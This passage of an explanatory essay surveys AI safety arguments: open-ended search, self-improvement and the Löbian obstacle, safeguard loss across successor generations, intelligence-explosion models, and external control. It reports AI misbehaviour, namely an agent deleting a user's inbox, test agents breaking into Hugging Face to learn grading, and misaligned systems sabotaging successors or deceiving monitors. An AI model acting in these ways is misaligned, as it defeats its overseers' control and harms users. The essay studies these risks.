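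Being hard to predict is also different from being harmful. A system could compose increasingly surprising melodies forever without hurting anyone, and a factory can pollute a river on a regular schedule. Sheth and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that their claim about alignment drifting over time does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires a separate notion of human values. Claims about harm don't follow from those two properties alone either, since the paper represents harm by a function h that need not be related to the loss. Novelty does mean that a system's harmless record is no assurance that it will stay harmless. But to conclude that the system is dangerous, one must also assume that its possible artifacts include seriously harmful ones and that its search can reach them. That assumption is plausible for biology, or for software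 with access to other people's computers, but not for Go.

The formal description of a safety failure is also too narrow. It covers the case in which an observer estimates that the risk is acceptable for one artifact but too high for a later one. The observer holds both estimates at the same time, so they can already see that the later artifact is riskier and can refuse to extend the approval. The formula leaves out the more worrying case, in which the observer underestimates the later risk.

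Sheth and colleagues give a real example of unpredictability involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people use for everyday tasks. One OpenClaw agent had an instruction to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, a routine that condenses the memory dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox while the user tried and failed to stop it remotely. This is a serious failure of control, but it is better evidence about agents that run for a long time than about open-endedness, because the agent lost an instruction rather than discovering anything, and deleting email is not novel.

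### Three levels of incentive

A forecast of trouble is useful only if designers can do something about it. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that they can steer an open-ended search as well as an ordinary one, and they explain why by separating three levels of incentive:

- The ideal objective is what the designers really want, which includes not causing harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
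- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can themselves learn.

In a directed search, the explicit incentives are close to the ideal objective. Developers who want an accurate image classifier, for example, reward accuracy. Developers of an open-ended search deliberately choose incentives that are further from their objective. If they want general intelligence, they might imitate biological evolution and reward survival and reproduction in a simulated world, on the hypothesis that intelligence will be among the many results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare these developers to economic regulators, who can change the rules under which companies invent things but cannot specify the inventions, and whose new rules may have effects far from those intended.

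The agent incentives create a second gap, because agents may not want what the search rewards. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but people mostly want food, sex and other things that led to children in their ancestors' environment. Hunger now contributes to obesity in rich countries, and birth control has separated sex from reproduction. Similarly, designers of an open-ended search might choose excellent explicit incentives and still get agents that want something else, and the difference might show only after a distribution shift.

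Sheth and colleagues add that a fixed reward at least helps people predict an ordinary system, since high-reward outcomes are more likely than low-reward ones. When a search rewards novelty, an observer can predict only that it will leave familiar territory, not where it will go.

Ecoffet and colleagues see these gaps as partly good. They point out that love, justice, creativity and most other things people value would disappear from a society devoted entirely to maximising reproduction. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans outgrew the incentives that produced them, and designers might want their agents to do the same. But humans are judging their own outcome here. A designer who had set up evolution to maximise reproduction would count birth control as a failure. AI agents that outgrew their incentives might likewise be pleased with the result while their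 designers were not. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise this problem and ask whether such agents would share human values or respect human beings. They suggest that the answer depends partly on whether there are objective moral truths that any rational agent could find, which philosophers dispute.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) traces the tension between creativity and control to how a system judges its own work. A system that could extend its own standards of evaluation might keep innovating after it had exhausted the ones its designers gave it, but it would also be hard to constrain because it could change those standards. Hughes and colleagues also consider it an open problem how to direct such a system towards any goal while keeping it open-ended. This is separate from whether people understand its products well enough to guide it. They note that the problem affects usefulness as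 well as safety. An undirected search through all of mathematics or all possible proteins may get lost among obscure theorems or useless molecules. Developers therefore have a practical reason to work on steering even if they are unconcerned about safety, although a system steered towards useful artifacts may still produce harmful ones.

### Evidence from breeding and evolution

Nobody has yet run a general open-ended AI system long enough to see how steerable it is. Ecoffet and colleagues look instead to living things, where they find evidence both for and against steerability.

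Breeding is the encouraging case. People turned wolves into dogs, and Ecoffet and colleagues report that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. The Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the fox experiment in 1959. According to *Human Social Evolution*, his team selected about the tamest 10 per cent of each generation, and the foxes came to seek human contact instead of fearing it. Their ears, tails and coats also changed, and they no longer mated strictly by season.

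However, the foxes descended from Canadian farm animals that breeders had already selected for docility over more than 50 generations, according to *Being a Dog*, a review of research on domestication. *Fear and Foxes* confirms the Canadian ancestry from DNA, and describes the evidence for a standard set of physical changes in domesticated animals as problematic. Most of the original foxes still reacted to people with fear or aggression, so the experiment did change the animals a great deal, but the figure of 30 generations does not measure how long it takes to tame a wild fox.

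Interventions in whole ecologies have often gone badly. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, and the toads caused ecological havoc without reducing the pest. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. Belyaev's fox experiment went better, probably more because of who did the selecting than because of the species. His team decided which foxes would breed, examined every generation and kept the animals on a farm. Nobody controlled which toads bred, and nobody could take them back after release. If AI is similar, developers could shape the products of an open-ended search fairly well while they choose what survives and keep the search enclosed, but much less well after release.

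Whether people could forecast such a search is a separate question, which biologists have long debated. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that anything like humans would evolve again if the tape of life were replayed from an early point. Simon Conway Morris held that evolution repeats itself because the problems living things face have a limited number of good solutions. He compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. Biologists now have ample evidence of both chance and repetition, and *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* describes the remaining question as whether anyone can predict when evolution will repeat itself.

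Biologists have since performed, on a small scale, the experiment Gould thought impossible. They start several identical populations, usually of microbes, in identical conditions and compare the results. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed many such experiments. Fitness often improves similarly across populations, while the particular traits vary more and the mutations vary most. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, draws on a broader range of evidence and similarly concludes that individual mutations are unpredictable, but that some predictability can emerge at higher levels over long periods.

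Blount and colleagues also report two findings that are less reassuring for forecasting AI systems. First, in an experiment with 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, even after more than 65,000 generations. Further replays showed that the ability depended on particular earlier mutations. An observer who had studied the other 11 populations would have had no reason to expect this ability. Second, populations that were equally fit in the conditions where they evolved often differed more when the experimenters moved them to new conditions. If AI systems behave similarly, runs that give the same results on every test might still give different results in use.

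### Forking one run into many

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a version of the replay experiment for computers. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a fixed time, copy its complete state, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies soon had little in common, chance events after the fork would matter a great deal, and even full knowledge of the shared history would not yield a good forecast. If the copies differed in detail but shared broader features, researchers could forecast those features. They could also use the copies to estimate the expected loss in the formal definition, which is an average over what the system might have done.

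The experiment closest to this proposal uses Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write and modify warriors over many rounds, each a search for a new warrior that could beat the earlier ones. They made 96 runs, each from a different starting warrior, and tested the resulting warriors against 317 written by people.

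Over the rounds, warriors from different runs became more alike in how well they did against each human opponent, but their code stayed as varied as before. An observer could therefore have used the other runs to forecast something about a run's behaviour, but not about its code. Kumar and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict from a warrior's code the share of human opponents it would beat or tie with. The model accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation, even though small changes to the code can completely change the result of a battle. This counts against the idea that a complex system can be predicted only by running it.

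The convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. According to the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Each run started from a different warrior, so the experiment did not test what happens when runs share a history and then separate. Most importantly, the experiment measured a warrior's behaviour only by its scores in battle. Two AI systems could have the same scores on every test and still differ in some rare action that mattered much more.

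Forking would measure predictability, but testing whether a system can be steered requires other methods. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a controller that receives a fully specified ideal objective and chooses explicit incentives to achieve it. Another option is to vary the settings of a search widely to find ones that reliably change the outcome. Kumar and colleagues found one such setting. When each new warrior had to beat up to ten earlier champions instead of only the last one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77 per cent. This is modest evidence for the higher-level regularities that Ecoffet and colleagues hope designers can exploit.

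### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, novelty is how original those artifacts are, and safety is how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm.

They call the trade-off structural, but they assert this more than they argue for it, and they do not derive it from their definition of open-endedness, which includes neither speed nor safety. Their evidence is again OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch while its public library of add-on skills grew to over 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. These figures show that the project grew faster than its security, as happens with many kinds of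 software, but not that a more careful project would have had to be slower or less inventive. Taken literally, the claim is also too strong, because fixing an obvious security hole in a badly designed system makes it safer without reducing speed or novelty. A strict trade-off could apply only among systems that are already as good as current methods allow, and better methods would move that limit.

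Still, the triangle plausibly arises because people take longer to check unfamiliar things. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a week and need one hour to check a familiar artifact but four to check a very unusual one. They can check 40 familiar artifacts or 10 unusual ones. If the system produces 20 unusual ones a week, half go unchecked unless someone slows the system down, makes its output less unusual or hires more reviewers. The severity of the trade-off depends on how difficult checking is. It is mild in mathematics, where a program can verify a surprising proof about as easily as a routine one, and severe for a new drug whose side effects may take years to appear.

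Sheth and colleagues draw moderate conclusions from their triangle. They recommend that designers make the balance explicit and choose it according to what is at stake, with more freedom for art and games than for medicine or robotics. They also suggest a budget that limits how much successive artifacts may differ. Their advice would be sensible even if the triangle were only a tendency.

Sheth and colleagues also reply to three opposing views. One is that groups of AI agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They answer that agents that coordinate in a controlled setting may not do so over long periods or with fewer constraints, and that a group can amplify failures as well as correct them. The ability to coordinate also doesn't ensure that the agents' goals are good.

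*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that open-endedness makes AI more robust, because agents that meet a wide variety of challenges in training cope better with unfamiliar tasks and partners. The Core War results support this. Warriors that the search had optimised against a single human opponent beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of human warriors on average, whereas warriors from runs with a growing list of opponents did better as the rounds went on. Sheth and colleagues accept the benefit but answer that the same processes can produce failures that are harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of superhuman Go programs, which had faced a long series of ever stronger versions of themselves. Researchers still found strategies that beat them and were simple enough for amateurs to learn, because novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a search covers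 every kind of situation. Robustness is also not enough to show that a system is safe, since a warrior that defeats more opponents is more capable, and this makes it safer only if it has the right opponents.

The third view holds that constraints on open-ended systems will not work and that excessive caution will delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want to restrict development broadly, and that early research on risks can preserve the benefits and prevent hasty regulation later. This addresses the worry about delay but not the claim that constraints will fail. If constraints do not work, the remaining safeguard is to keep open-ended systems out of places where a failure would be severe or irreversible. Sheth and colleagues say their central concern is unconstrained deployment in such places.

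## The case that self-improvement outruns human checking

An open-ended search can surprise people even if the program running it never changes. Self-improvement causes a different problem because it replaces the system people tested with one they haven't tested. The argument that this is a separate way of losing control starts with the approval of a single successor, then covers a long line of successors, each inheriting something from the one before, and how quickly they could follow one another.

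### Approving a successor without predicting it

Vinge's principle is that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. It holds for the same reason as Yampolskiy's proof and has the same exceptions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that a designer who approves a successor smarter than themselves must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, what state it will be in or what it will do. This applies both to human engineers and to AI systems that build their own replacements.

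Designers can still have good reasons for approval. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. As *Vingean reflection* explains, they understood how it searched through continuations, and concluded that it was trying to win and would play competently. But they had written the search themselves, whereas a language model's methods come from training.

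### A machine that demands proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a much stricter standard. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. It begins with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically a formula for the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works as follows:

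1. While the problem solver acts in the world, the proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof about that program.
2. The proof must establish that running the rewrite now would bring more expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the solver, the searcher or both.

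If the machine leaves its code as it is, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A rewrite therefore has to be better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the accepted changes globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

If its axioms were true, a Gödel machine would never make a change that lowered its expected utility, as measured by its original utility function. But this doesn't guarantee that the function measures what its designers want. If a robot vacuum cleaner built this way had a utility function that counted dirt collected, it might prove that puncturing its own dust bag was an improvement, because it could then collect the same dirt again.

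Requiring proof also means rejecting some real improvements. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) formalize this limit in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a given input, and 0 otherwise. To confirm that a new program is better than an old one, the gate has to establish that the old one will never output 1, even if it runs forever. No sound proof system can do this for every such program, so a gate that relies on one is incomplete and misses infinitely many improvements.

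Moser and colleagues also proved that no automated gate can be both sound and complete. Their counterexample, as in the halting problem, is a program whose behavior contradicts the gate's verdict on it. The counterexample fails if the gate judges programs only by what they do within a time limit. The result also holds for a gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the counterexample harder to build, but a system that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them. The theorem covers only procedures that a computer can carry out and that always finish, so it does not apply to a human reviewer.

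Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that recent systems named after the Gödel machine in practice rely on benchmark scores and statistical estimates instead of proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even a designer willing to accept the cost of proof meets a further difficulty if the successor will also make its decisions by proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that parent and successor both reason in the same formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The successor will take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. By Vinge's principle, the parent doesn't know which actions these will be, so it cannot inspect the proofs in advance. It needs a general principle that covers every action b:

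If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step, even though the parent already relies on T for its own decisions. By the theorem, if T includes basic arithmetic and proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. When S is "b is safe", a parent that could prove this implication could also prove b safe without knowing anything about b. The same holds for every action, including dangerous ones. So if T never proves a dangerous action safe, the parent cannot prove the implication for all actions, and it has no proof that a successor reasoning exactly as it does is safe.

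Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that such a theory T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent. So "S is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

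A parent can get round the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker theory. If the parent has the principle about T as an extra axiom, it can approve a successor that reasons in T alone. But that successor can approve only one with an even weaker theory, so a parent with ten such axioms, each added on top of the last, can start a line of only ten successors. Letting agents trust their successors without any reason avoids the contradiction but leads to what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point leaves it to its future self, which does the same, so the button never gets pressed.

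Other researchers change the kind of reasoning the agent uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and constructs two that do not. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason in probabilities. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They sketch a proof that an agent which chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. But such an agent has already decided everything its later self will do, so Vinge's principle has no role. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, the first version of their result requires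 the agent to assume that its separate decisions fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They add that theorems of this sort are still far from giving much practical advice.

A more practical approach separates the checker from whatever proposes the changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a programming language whose programs can change how the language itself works, provided that each change comes with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so the proposer can be an untrusted language model. For example, the checker accepts a change that makes "(2 3 4)" multiply the three numbers, but rejects one that would double every numerical result. This works because "gives the same result as before" has an exact meaning in a programming language. Nobody has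 a comparable definition of "still safe" for a language model's parameters.

The Löbian obstacle blocks the most obvious way to make the approval of successors rigorous, and the known ways around it cover only simplified agents. It does not prevent anyone from building successors, since neither AI developers nor language models reason in a single fixed theory. Developers are therefore likely to keep approving successors based on good but imperfect tests, and small imperfections can add up.

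### Errors passed from one generation to the next

Suppose that each generation preserves some safeguard, such as a refusal to disable monitoring, with probability 0.99. If failures are independent and nobody ever repairs one, the chance that the safeguard survives 50 generations is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If each generation has a 0.99 chance of preserving a safeguard, the chance that the safeguard survives 69 generations is about one half. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations, developers would have to limit the chance of losing it to about one in 5,000 per generation. The 0.99 is only an illustration, and the real loss rate could differ between safeguards and rise as systems become harder to test.

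Repairing safeguards makes a large difference. If people restore a missing safeguard with probability c in each generation, the chance that it is in place settles at c/(c + 0.01).

| Chance of repair per generation | Long-run chance that the safeguard is in place | Average length of a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | permanent |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 generations |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2 generations |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.1 generations |

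Even with excellent repair, the chance of at least one lapse in 50 generations remains 0.39. If a single lapse could do irreversible harm, developers need to catch the loss before they deploy the successor. A test that catches nine in ten losses at that stage cuts the loss rate to 0.001 and raises the chance of no lapses in 50 generations to 0.95.

Correlation between failures can help or hurt. Suppose that half of all training methods never lose the safeguard and the other half lose it with probability 0.02 per generation. The loss rate still averages 0.01 at the start, but a developer who picks one method at random and keeps it has a 0.68 chance of preserving the safeguard for 50 generations, because the failures are concentrated in the bad methods. Correlation hurts a developer who relies on backups. Two independent safeguards, each with a 0.39 chance of failing over 50 generations, both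 fail with probability of about 0.16, but if the same flaw disables both, that probability stays at 0.39.

Bad aims are worse than random errors because a system with bad aims may work against repair. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones. In the table, such sabotage would push the chance of repair towards zero when repair was most needed. Sabotage requires a system that has such an aim, can influence its successor's training and escapes notice, so it is a much stronger assumption than an occasional mistake.

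Some inherited errors are self-limiting. Zhang and colleagues describe model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. They also report that most loops in which a model improves itself without outside feedback soon stop making progress. A fault that makes a system less capable tends to show up in tests and to slow the production of successors. The loss of a safeguard may not have either effect, and it can even raise a test score if the safeguard was lowering performance on that test.

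Moser and colleagues constructed a case in which a line of systems gets worse although no system has bad aims and the gate applies its test perfectly. A benchmark gives each system a fixed time for each task. Every update makes one more task fast enough to count, but breaks another task that the system used to solve slowly. With six tasks, the scores run as follows:

| Generation | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved given enough time |
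|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the score it checks keeps rising. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally running a longer test, which would reveal the loss. How often that is possible depends on how quickly new generations arrive.

### How fast the line could advance

Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and the chief scientist of OpenAI, examine a loop of recursive self-improvement that runs through software alone. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Their model is

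dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The model describes the period after full automation, when AI systems supply all the labour. Chan and colleagues assume that E is then proportional to A, since software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers. It follows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

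The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, growth in labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of research, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

Averaging over the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. With β still at 1.01, a tenfold speed-up would take about 31 months if r were 1.2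 and about nine months if r were 1.9.

By these figures, the time to respond shrinks fastest near the end. A six-month safety review that began on the first day would span between one and two doublings. One that ended with the ninth doubling would span more than five, so the system under review would be long out of date. There would also be more work to check. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers OpenAI already uses to run its models could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models. Even at the lower figure, 5,000 human staff reviewing for eight hours a day would have 72 seconds to check each artificial researcher's daily output.

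The estimates of r only weakly support such a precise timetable. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. But most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher. The average λ is also surprisingly large, implying that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. The economic theory behind the model assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

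### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could slow the loop. The calculation accounts for diminishing returns, through β, but leaves out the other three: limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time.

The evidence on whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion is mixed. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but developers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so. Training data could also run short, since the supply of internet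 text is growing too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own practice material and check the results in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments.

Chan and colleagues have only theoretical evidence that fast enough automation of other tasks could make up for those that are hard to automate. They have no direct evidence on slow processes, such as the largest training runs, which can take three months or more. However, developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one. These frictions make 17 months look like an optimistic estimate of how soon a tenfold speed-up could come, though none of them clearly rules it out.

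### Generation time and the onset of acceleration

Ord's model focuses on the last friction. He defines generation time as the time between an improved system and the further improvement it helps to make. In the model of Chan and colleagues, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, so infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. They don't expect this, and accept that the mathematics breaks down before then. Ord proved that in a loop with separate steps, growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time never falls below some fixed length, growth can still be faster than exponential but can't become infinite in a finite time.

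Human checkers can fall behind even if the time between generations never shrinks. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current capability, so that capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. Reviewers have three months for each successor, but the first is twice as capable as the system they last understood, and the fourth is 43 times as capable. Ord worries that such jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

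Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when acceleration begins to feed on itself. He borrows an idea from epidemiology, the reproduction number:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research, χ is the share of that boost that survives testing and integration into a successor, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability. A company could cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration, or could advance quickly without crossing it by spending more money, so a steep benchmark curve is not a reliable warning that the threshold has been crossed.

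In Burtsev's model, the length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can grow. The growth rate cannot exceed ln R divided by the cycle time, where R is the reproduction number. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain takes at least about ten months to double, and halving the cycle halves that minimum. Burtsev also expects R to fall again as research in a given paradigm becomes harder, so self-amplification may be temporary. But companies can raise one another's R. If two companies each have an R of 0.8 on their own and each gains 0.3 from the other's advances, their combined R is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Restraint by one company may therefore not keep the whole industry below the threshold.

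### How much of the case requires full autonomy

The 17-month timetable applies only after full automation. If people still did a tenth of the work at today's pace, and everything else had to wait for them, progress could be at most ten times as fast as it is now. Burtsev's threshold doesn't require full automation, because he treats human researchers as part of the loop. Vinge's principle and the arithmetic of inherited errors also apply while people take part, since a human developer can approve a successor without foreseeing its behaviour or noticing that it has lost a safeguard.

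But people also fix most of the problems, and Chan and colleagues expect this safeguard to weaken gradually. As AI systems take over more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice a problem and may lose the expertise to fix it. Reviewers already have a heavy workload. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents caused no known harm outside the companies.

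Human review is one of the slow steps in the loop, so self-improvement cannot outrun it as long as developers wait for each review to finish. The case therefore depends on the mathematics and on the claim that competition will push developers to cut review short. If review is the slowest step, a company that spends three months on it completes four generations a year, while a rival that spends three weeks completes seventeen.

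## The case that prediction and control can be good enough

Engineers can rarely predict everything. An airline cannot predict which of its engines will fail next, but it knows roughly how often engines fail, trains its pilots to land with a failed engine, and grounds the fleet if the failure rate rises. Many AI developers, and some of their critics, think people can manage AI systems in much the same way. On this view, safety depends on reliable estimates of outcomes and rates, such as how often an agent oversteps its permissions and how much damage results.

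Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a monitor misses 5 per cent of those attempts, and one in ten of the missed attempts does damage that nobody can undo. The rate of irreversible damage is then

0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0000005,

or one case in two million tasks. Nobody has to predict which task it will be. But someone does have to measure each factor under conditions like those of real use. If the agent has learned what the monitor looks for, and the monitor misses half the attempts instead of a twentieth, the true rate is ten times higher.

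### Control from outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies gradually and through human institutions. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but dispute that this must give AI more power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They would concentrate on limiting AI's power, whereas many safety researchers doubt that people can keep power away from a sufficiently capable system and so concentrate on giving it good aims.

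People who think prediction and control can be good enough regard two familiar proposals as extremes. One leaves safety decisions to the model. The other requires a person to approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. Engineers already use many methods between these extremes. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker halts operations when a measurement crosses a threshold. Designers can also make actions reversible, have a second model judge proposed actions, and send doubtful cases to a person.

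*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies an established method of this kind to AI. The method treats an organisation and its machines as a structure of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, analysts ask what happens if it never comes, comes when it shouldn't, comes too late or ends too soon. A command to pause an AI agent, for example, might never come because nobody logs the relevant activity, it might come after the agent has copied data elsewhere, or staff might lift the pause before they understand what went wrong. Analysts can find all three weaknesses without predicting what the agent will do.

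Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI systems with important work only after the systems have succeeded at less important work. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take the instruction literally and ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would switch it off long before letting it run a factory. A deceptive system is harder to catch this way, since it would behave well until the stakes were high. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that defenders can inspect a system's internals and place further defences outside it.

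*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) extends the argument to self-improvement. Many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. A cleverer successor still lacks the password, the budget or the licence. This is persuasive for limits that people enforce, but less so for limits that software enforces, because a cleverer successor may be better at finding holes in software.

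In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents found such holes while taking a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how the test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The second concession damages their original argument more, because making a system earn trust in stages protects people while it is still unproven in use, but these agents did their damage before the first stage began.

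Kapoor and Narayanan think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up. The misbehaviour of these agents came to light while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. They argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in, though more capable agents will need new ones. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect extra money to achieve more if developers spend it on control rather than alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough, along with five other theses of the original essay. Much of this dispute depends on whether people can improve their controls as fast as developers improve the agents, which in turn depends partly on how well anyone can forecast the next model's abilities.

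### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and its training loss measures how badly it does so. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that this loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

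L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, since no model can predict text perfectly. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81.

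Developers have successfully extrapolated such curves over long ranges. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used up to 10,000 times less computing power.

But the loss is an average over all the training text, so it does not determine any particular ability. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing a dangerous chemical procedure. A model that raises the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 1 to 99 per cent has learned the procedure, yet its average loss falls by less than 0.000005, which is too little to see on the loss curve. Two models with the same loss can also behave differently after developers train them further by rewarding them for completing tasks.

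### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected many examples, including arithmetic, in which performance stayed near chance up to a certain scale and then rose steeply. If dangerous abilities behaved this way, tests on small models would give no warning of them.

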